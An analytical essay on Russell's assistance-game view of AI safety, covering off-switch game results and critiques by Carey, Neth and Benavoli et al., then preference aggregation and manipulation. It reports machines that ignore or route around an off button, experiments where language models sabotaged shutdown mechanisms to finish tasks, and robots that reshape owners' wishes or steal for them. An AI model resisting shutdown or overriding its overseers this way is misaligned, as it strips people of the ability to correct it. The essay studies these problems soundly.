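Russell replied to Alexander that a machine could become so certain of something false only if someone started it with a prior that gives probability zero to everything except stationery. He also pointed out that resisting to keep observing is itself an action, so the machine should ask about that too, unless resisting is guaranteed to be harmless.

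This second reply is right within the model, but the machine has reason to ask only if it thinks that stopping might be better. In Alexander's example, the machine is unsure about the colour, but it expects carrying on to be better than stopping whichever of its theories is true. Robbie is in the same position when he knows that U is between 5 and 15, and therefore positive.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine would stop asking, even while uncertain, once it no longer expected further evidence to be worth collecting. From then on it would act on the average of its remaining theories, which is in effect a fixed objective. He thinks that for any learning rule anyone can now write down, this average would be so far from human values that acting on it would destroy everything people care about.

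Russell thought this much too pessimistic. He wrote that if the prior excludes people's true utility function but includes one that is "0.1% different", they would still get at least 99.9 percent of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve alone. But Yudkowsky worries that a description of our preferences could look nearly right and still lead to terrible results once a powerful machine maximised it. Russell measures the 0.1% difference by its results, which assumes that this won't happen.

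Alexander did not take a side, but he thought the dispute depended on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of our preferences that nobody could correct. That seems the right question, because an off switch is mainly for machines that have gone wrong, and the theorem offers least protection when a machine has wrong beliefs about us.

### A fault inside the machine

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already worked through such cases. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the older name for assistance games.) In his example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value the risky action has. In 90 percent of games, the machine has the correct formula for her reward. In the rest, the formula contains a sign error that makes the machine mistake the loss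 of 50 for a gain of 54. With this error, it takes the risky action whatever she says, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. The loss of 50 occurs in only 5 percent of games, but that makes the expected value of the whole game negative.

An off button doesn't help if the machine can ignore it. By the machine's own formula, nothing it could learn from the human's order would make stopping worthwhile. If its programmers hard-code it to obey the button, she can order the safe action and press the button if the machine disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine will use any way it finds around the button. Carey also considers paying the machine to shut down. A large payment makes even a working machine shut down. A payment equal to what the machine expects to lose works if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the button would leave it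 slightly better off.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes that the machine's beliefs are correct. Carey's examples use a sign error, but he notes that a wrong prior could cause the same problem.

Smitha Milli and her Berkeley colleagues Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell had suggested a partial remedy in 2017. A machine should obey for a trial period while checking whether its model predicts the person's orders, and if the predictions are poor, it should keep obeying. Carey's counterexample is a machine that can't tell a better action from a worse one. The person orders the better action every time, but because the two actions look the same to the machine, it concludes that its predictions are perfect. After the trial period it always does the worse one. If the better action is shutting down, it ignores every later order to shut down.

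Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify, that works even if they have made large mistakes elsewhere, and that the machine has no incentive to remove. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the assistance-game framework, so he isn't rejecting Russell's approach.

### Listening without obeying

Even a machine with sensible beliefs might not wait. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) changes the hotel example so that U lies between −10 and 90, which makes Robbie 90 percent sure that Harriet would like the hotel. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average, and waiting for her answer is worth 40.5 if the answer is sure to be reliable. But Robbie should book without waiting if the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2 percent. Her answer could mislead him if he misheard her, or if she lied or deceived herself.

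That figure depends on errors being equally likely whatever the stakes. If they cluster in low-stakes cases, as in the more favorable model, Harriet could be wrong nearly 8 percent of the time before Robbie stopped waiting. Neth's conclusion still holds, because a more confident Robbie would tolerate fewer errors under either model.

His more original argument separates learning from deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likened their theorem to the classic result that an agent never expects to do worse by getting free information before it decides. But when Robbie waits for Harriet's answer, he also commits to obeying it. If her answers are misleading 2 percent of the time, Robbie loses nothing by listening to her, but he should book the hotel whatever she says.

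A machine also might not value the information. The classic result assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is sure that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth points out that a cautious agent, which gives extra weight to the worst case, may avoid evidence that could mislead it. Exact updating is also intractable in general, so a real machine can only approximate it and may know that its updates are sometimes wrong.

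Milli and her co-authors argued that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that simply obeys. Neth accepts that Robbie can reasonably ignore Harriet if his prior is reasonable. But we could not know that it was, and a wrongly confident machine would overrule us for the same reason as a rightly confident one. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify our preferences correctly. Once people can make mistakes, designers have to get the prior right instead, which Neth presumes is just as hard.

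We also have a reason to want an off switch even if the machine knows our preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the machine might lack some fact about the world that Harriet has, and so choose something she knows would be disastrous.

### The off switch as a signalling game

In the original game, Robbie's beliefs about U are given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, show where those beliefs might come from. In a signalling game, one player knows something the other doesn't and sends a message about it. The message here is a list of Harriet's past choices, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. Robbie uses the list to estimate how much she would like a new recipe. He then makes the new recipe, keeps her usual one or asks her. Harriet has bounded rationality, meaning that random noise affects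 her choices and she often confuses recipes she likes about equally.

Benavoli and his colleagues assume that Robbie knows how noisy Harriet is and that his prior is common knowledge. In the basic version, her message is honest and sending it doesn't reduce utility. They prove that Robbie should always wait for a perfectly rational Harriet if he is uncertain, and should never wait for a noisy Harriet if he is certain. If he is uncertain and she is noisy, the answer depends on how uncertain he is and how noisy she is. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference to a fallible person, but not sufficient. This repeats the 2016 result in a more realistic setting. If sending a message does reduce utility, a Robbie who is certain won't wait even for a perfectly rational Harriet. An earlier reworking, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), modelled an irrational person as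 someone who minimises her own utility, which Benavoli and his colleagues find counterintuitive.

They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of her tastes, as an ordinary neural network does, never asked, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. They conclude that systems that ignore uncertainty risk disabling their own off switches, but this goes too far because they count every decision not to ask as disabling the switch. A robot that serves an unfamiliar risotto without asking may still stop when someone shouts at it.

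*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by the same three researchers, considers options that a person can't rank. People who rate chatbot answers usually have to pick one, even if each is better in a different way, and they may pick the other if asked again. The machine then judges them to be less rational than they are, which gives it a reason not to defer to them. The remedy is to let people say they can't choose.

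Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown command lexical priority over the task, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for evading the command. They show that a machine with such preferences can shut down on command, refrain from causing or preventing the command, and still be useful. This restores deference by writing it into the machine's preferences, whereas Russell had hoped it would follow from uncertainty alone.

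Getting a real system to have such preferences is a separate problem. The same paper describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which developers intend to take precedence over everything else.

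### What "provably beneficial" guarantees

In an early set of slides, Russell wrote "Provably* beneficial* AI", and both words with asterisks need qualifying. His essay of the same name defines a provably beneficial machine as one whose availability raises the human's expected reward, whatever her actual reward function is. He says one can prove this "in some cases", under assumptions that are "reasonable (if not strictly true)". In his later *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he claims only that, under the paper's assumptions, people will not be worse off on average.

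In slides from 2019, Russell lists two easily confused theorems under the off-switch model, one about the robot's incentive to let people switch it off and one about its being provably beneficial. If Robbie waits and Harriet decides correctly, she gets the larger of U and 0, so she can't end up worse off than without him, even if his prior is badly wrong. But his prior determines whether he waits. Suppose he is sure that U is between 5 and 15, expects booking the hotel to gain her 10, and thinks she might make a mistake. If U is really −30, he books the hotel without waiting and she loses 30.

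The guarantee compares having the machine with not having it, so a provably beneficial assistant could still be much worse than another design. It also covers only the average outcome, so some outcomes could be very bad. Nor does the proof show that the machine, as built, satisfies its assumptions. Neth sees a dilemma, because strong assumptions lead to interesting theorems that may not apply to real machines, while weak assumptions apply to more machines but prove little. He leaves open the possibility that someone will find assumptions in between. Until then, it would be safer to build in a shutdown mechanism of the kind Carey wanted and treat the machine's uncertainty as a backup.

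## Whose objectives, and are they preferences?

So far Robbie has served only Harriet, but Russell's definition refers to "our" objectives, and people want different things. The word also leaves out everything that isn't human, so krill, cows and whales count only as far as people care about them. In Sean Carroll's podcast interview *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell says that there are probably a thousand times more Antarctic krill than people, and that a machine will favour us over them only if its designers build that in.

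### Adding up what people want

Russell starts from utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill made popular and which tells us to produce the greatest happiness overall. Put preferences in place of happiness, and a machine would rate each outcome x by a weighted sum of how good it is for each person:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a machine must work like this if it meets three conditions, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) sets out. The machine and all the people must choose as if to maximise expected utility, the people must agree on the probabilities, and the machine must prefer one prospect to another whenever everyone does.

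The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi thought they should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person they would turn out to be should assign an equal chance to being each one. But equal weights mean little without a common unit of utility. If we multiply all of Harriet's utilities by ten, she makes the same choices but has ten times the influence on the sum, so a machine can't infer the right unit from her choices.

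### Betting on a cake

People also disagree about probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, imagine that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them expects 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. They both therefore prefer the second arrangement, in which they bet on the cake's colour.

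A robot with fixed weights would never settle this bet. Let Alice's weight be w and Bob's 1 − w. Whatever colour the robot sees, splitting the cake equally scores 20, giving it all to Alice scores 30w, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − w). The robot therefore splits the cake if w is between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise gives it all to the same person whatever its colour. To settle the bet, the robot has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what it observes. If the weights start equal, seeing a red cake changes them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, compared with 20 for splitting it.

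*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) extends this to machines that make many decisions in a row. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would make one person better off without making another worse off, with each person judging by their own beliefs. A machine following such a policy must give more or less weight to each person's objectives over time, depending on how well that person's beliefs predicted what the machine observes.

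That might suit a treaty between two well-informed governments. It is less attractive as a rule for humanity, because influence would shift towards people who forecast well, many of whom are presumably better off already. Bob also accepted the bet only because he was wrong about the cake, and he ends up with nothing. The 2017 paper assumes that the parties know one another's beliefs and agree on the policy before the machine starts, which future generations can't do.

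### Somalia, monsters and malice

Russell himself raises some of the best objections to the sum. In his Science Focus article, Harriet comes home very hungry after missing lunch and asks Robbie to make dinner. He tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. He is right according to the sum, since a meal does more good for someone who is starving than for Harriet.

Russell's objection is mostly commercial. In a passage from the book that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, he writes that nobody would buy such a robot, so it would help nobody. He suggests giving the robot, Robbie, some loyalty to his owner, Harriet, perhaps based on what she paid for him, or having society compensate her for his time. If people can buy loyalty, the preferences of the rich will count for more. Markets already work that way, but favoring the rich is quite different from achieving "our objectives".

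The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", whose joys and miseries are so much greater than anyone else's that a utilitarian would give it far more than its share. Russell adds that even if no such monsters exist, people may pretend to be one. This undermines one of the best features of assistance games, which is that when Robbie serves only Harriet, they share a reward and she gains nothing by misleading him. Once he also serves Bob, she gains by exaggerating how much a cold dinner upsets her, and Robbie has only behaviour to learn from. Designers could rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, but that would give extra weight to the wishes of people who don't much mind either way.

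Some people want others to suffer. In his 2019 slides, Russell proposes to "zero out" sadism, pride and envy. Suppose Alice's utility is her own wellbeing plus k times Bob's. If k is negative, she enjoys his misfortune, and the machine would treat k as zero. Few people will object to that in principle, but the machine would have to distinguish spite from a desire for justice, since a victim who wants her attacker in prison also wants someone to suffer.

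A positive k is also a problem. If Bob has twenty devoted friends, his wellbeing enters the sum twenty-one times, while a hermit's enters once. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that Harsanyi's theorem most naturally fits preferences about one's own welfare, whereas Russell's "preferences" cover everything a person cares about.

### A robot loyal to its owner

Each robot could avoid adding up different people's preferences by serving only its owner. Russell argues in the book that if Harriet were selfish, her loyal robot Robbie would steal from online bank accounts. If the law made Harriet liable, Robbie would steal undetectably. He would also find endless legal ways to benefit her at other people's expense, such as cutting in line at the checkout. According to Russell, people mostly don't exploit such loopholes because they understand the moral principle behind the rule or aren't ingenious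 enough to find them.

Hanson replies that Russell seems to imagine a world in which only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone had one, the other robots would watch for violations and coordinate to discourage them, and cheating would be no worse than it is with clever human servants. He also points out that any extra weight given to Harriet, which Russell allows, could lead Robbie to steal for her.

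He is right about the extra weight, but how Robbie behaves depends on its size. If Robbie counts Harriet twice as much as a stranger, he robs the stranger only when Harriet gains more than half of what the stranger loses. A completely loyal Robbie would ruin the stranger to save her a penny. Weights alone don't make Robbie respect property, since even a perfectly impartial Robbie would steal from a millionaire if Harriet needed the money more and nobody else was harmed.

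Hanson's policing should work best when the victim has a good robot and a loss worth investigating. It looks weaker for people who can't afford a robot and for harms that cost each of a million people a few cents.

In November 2026 Russell gave the public's interests more weight. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) summarises an interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR in which he proposed that AI systems should stay uncertain about their goals and, when they lack information, put humanity's interests before the individual user's. He also worried that people would use freely available models to make biological weapons, and the proposal makes good sense for that risk. If a machine can't determine whether a question about a virus comes from a vaccine researcher, it should put everyone else's interests first.

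It is harder to apply as a general rule because a machine always lacks some information and usually knows more about its user than about humanity. Following the rule literally, Robbie might go back to Somalia.

### Would people and companies pass?

The definition would be very demanding if it applied to people. Most people pursue their own goals most of the time, and nobody thinks Harriet wicked for eating dinner while others go hungry. Russell holds machines to a stricter standard because a machine has no preferences of its own, so it gives up nothing by serving others. A person who served only everyone's combined preferences would have to give up most of her own life.

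Russell asks Carroll to think of the fossil fuel industry as an algorithm with replaceable human components, which maximises a stream of profits and is destroying the world while we fail to stop it. If a company has no preferences beyond those of the people involved, nothing in the definition exempts it from being judged by whether its actions can be expected to achieve our objectives. This doesn't mean that pursuing profit is always harmful. A bakery, like a GPS, can pursue one fixed objective without doing much damage.

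Russell dismisses the idea of copying human brains into computers because we wouldn't understand how the copies worked. Hanson answers that the same argument would count against creating more humans, whose objectives are just as opaque. The best defence of Russell is probably that people are roughly equal in power and can restrain one another, but fast, copyable minds might not stay equal to us for long.

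### Mistakes and mixed feelings

Even one person's preferences are hard to infer. In Science Focus, Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine shouldn't conclude that she wanted to lose, but to avoid that mistake it needs to understand how people make decisions, and he says we are "mostly in the dark" about that. The error model in the off-switch game, in which people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake, doesn't help much with a blunder that loses the game.

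Her move fits two theories equally well: she may want to win and be playing badly, or want to lose and be playing well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler theories can't rule out theories like the second. They suggest assuming that people use their limited time and mental effort sensibly, and giving more weight to decisions they have thought about for longer. That seems a good assumption, but designers have to supply it, since the behaviour fits either theory.

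Some people don't have a settled preference. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes an experiencing self, which feels each moment, from a remembering self, which judges the whole experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. Suppose one treatment causes pain of 8 out of 10 for two minutes, and another causes the same pain followed by a minute at 4. The longer treatment causes more pain in total, 20 against 16. But if the remembering self averages the worst minute and the last, it rates the longer treatment at 6 and the shorter one at 8, so it prefers the longer one. Russell suggests to Carroll that this preference may be perfectly rational, because a terrible memory can go on hurting for years. He leaves open which self a machine should serve when they disagree.

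Russell is firmer about circular preferences. If you prefer pizza B to pizza A, C to B, and A to C, no machine can satisfy you, though it can still make sure you get some pizza.

People also don't know how they will like things they haven't tried. Russell has never tasted durian and doesn't know whether he would love it or hate it. A school-leaver choosing between coal mining and librarianship has the same problem. The basic assistance game assumes that the human already knows her preferences and only the robot has to learn them. Real people would be learning their preferences too, so the machine couldn't treat a refusal as conclusive evidence of what is good for them.

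### Changing what people want

Russell's definition doesn't specify whether a machine should achieve the objectives we have now or those we'll have later. If it should achieve the later ones, it can do well by changing them. Suppose Harriet wants to be a concert pianist, and help from her robot, Robbie, would give her a 10 percent chance. Robbie could instead make her content to watch television, and he would be certain to succeed. If fulfilling the wishes she ends up with is worth 1 and failing is worth 0, helping her has an expected score of 0.1, while changing her has a score of 1. Russell sees the same incentive in social media algorithms, though their objective sounds less kind.

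Judging both plans by the wishes Harriet has today removes the incentive to change those wishes. She doesn't now want to be a contented television viewer, so that plan scores 0. This approach also fits Russell's idea of preferences as rankings of whole futures, which can include futures where a machine has altered her. But it creates the opposite incentive, to keep her wishes from changing. If Harriet might lose interest in the piano and take up law, Robbie has a reason to keep her from finding out about law.

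Russell says designers must stop machines from satisfying preferences by modifying them, but he doesn't claim to know how. He tells Carroll that the instability of preferences is conceptually very difficult, and asks whether the machine should satisfy today's self or tomorrow's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think any answer must distinguish legitimate from illegitimate changes of mind, and that there is no obvious way to do so. They add that people in oppressive conditions may learn to want less. A machine that served those reduced wishes would help preserve those conditions without manipulating anyone.

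### The case against preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target. Formally, a preference only ranks options and leaves out the reasons for the ranking. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) raises the same objection. Reasons matter when a machine faces a new situation. If a guest turns down steak, we need to know whether she was thinking of animals, her heart or the price before we offer her salmon. Russell's machine could include such reasons among its hypotheses about her, so this objection alone doesn't defeat his approach.

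The harder problem is that a utility function puts everything on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may find neither country better and still not be indifferent, since an extra hundred dollars would settle the choice for an indifferent person but not for them. Giving each country a single number can't represent that.

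Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, takes this further, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Spizzirri argues that if liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, an assistance game has no "true utility function" to find. Spizzirri considers Russell's use of uncertainty a real improvement on earlier methods, but objects that the machine is uncertain only about which utility function a person has, not about whether she has one. That is correct for the basic assistance game. Its prior leaves out the possibility that she has no utility function, so if she has none, the machine would become confident about a trade-off she never made.

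The remedy is again to allow for such gaps, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the machine leave those choices to the person. Spizzirri thinks this only postpones the problem, because a machine that has to act must pick a weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask somebody every time. But the emigrant also has to act, by either going or staying. If neither country is better, the machine makes no mistake by helping the emigrant do either, though it would be wrong to make the choice for them.

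Spizzirri's other argument comes from David Hume, who held that no set of facts can by itself show what anyone ought to do. People may pick an option out of conviction, on a whim, to fit in or because they misread it, and the record of the choice is the same in each case. Russell can reply that he doesn't derive the "ought" from behaviour. He assumes that machines ought to serve our preferences and uses behaviour to find out what those are. Spizzirri answers that this only moves the gap between facts and "ought" into the assumption. It does, but at least the assumption is explicit, so we can ask whether it is right. Russell himself makes an exception for malice, which he would exclude however clearly people's behaviour revealed it.

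Some criticism of preferences applies better to how chatbots are trained than to Russell's view. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says that many of the datasets used to train chatbots contain largely nonsensical conversations, in which raters choose the less absurd of two unrealistic answers. Such choices reveal very little about how anyone wants the future to go.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that machines should follow standards that suit their roles and that the people affected have negotiated. A good assistant would help its user, leave the hard choices to her and refuse to harm others. In one of their examples, users are asked whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, and adding up preferences would favour the model, but a fair agreement might give the copyright holders a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that any developer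 would build a machine to serve everyone impartially, and they fear that such a machine would concentrate power.

This deals with Harriet's dinner much better than the sum does, since a household robot's role is to make dinner. But Russell's argument about loopholes also applies to negotiated standards. A very capable machine that only obeyed the standards could find behaviour that they permit but everyone hates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept standards that people would hypothetically agree to, and a machine can hardly predict those without learning what people want. Preferences look more useful as evidence for such standards than as something to maximise, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose using them in roughly this way.

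### Russell's reply on values

Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema, argued that humanity has no single conception of the good life to align machines with. Russell replied in the magazine that he knows of nobody in the field who thinks there is one universal set of values to put into a machine. He wants a separate model of each person's preferences, billions in all, and notes that Facebook already keeps more than two billion profiles. A machine that maximised the total satisfaction of those preferences would follow Chinese preferences when an action affected only Chinese people, and likewise for Americans. When an action affected both, Russell said, someone would have to make trade-offs, whether an AI system, the UN or God.

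This is a good answer to the objections that Russell wants to impose his own values on the world and that people disagree. It doesn't address the emigrant, whose conflict is within one person, or the choice of a common unit. Russell adds that when a religious belief requires killing you, your right to life wins "every time". Simply adding up preferences can't guarantee that, because enough fervent believers could outweigh one victim. Here, as with malice, he relies on a moral rule to limit the sum, so his position is closer to that of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues than his talk of maximising preferences suggests.

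Russell's strongest point is that the survival of the human race isn't a moral dilemma. He writes that machines could get most moral dilemmas wrong without catastrophe. The mathematics of adding up preferences supports this, because if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome has the higher total whatever positive weights and units we choose. Disputes about aggregation therefore matter a great deal for dividing benefits among people, but much less for avoiding a disaster that almost nobody wants.
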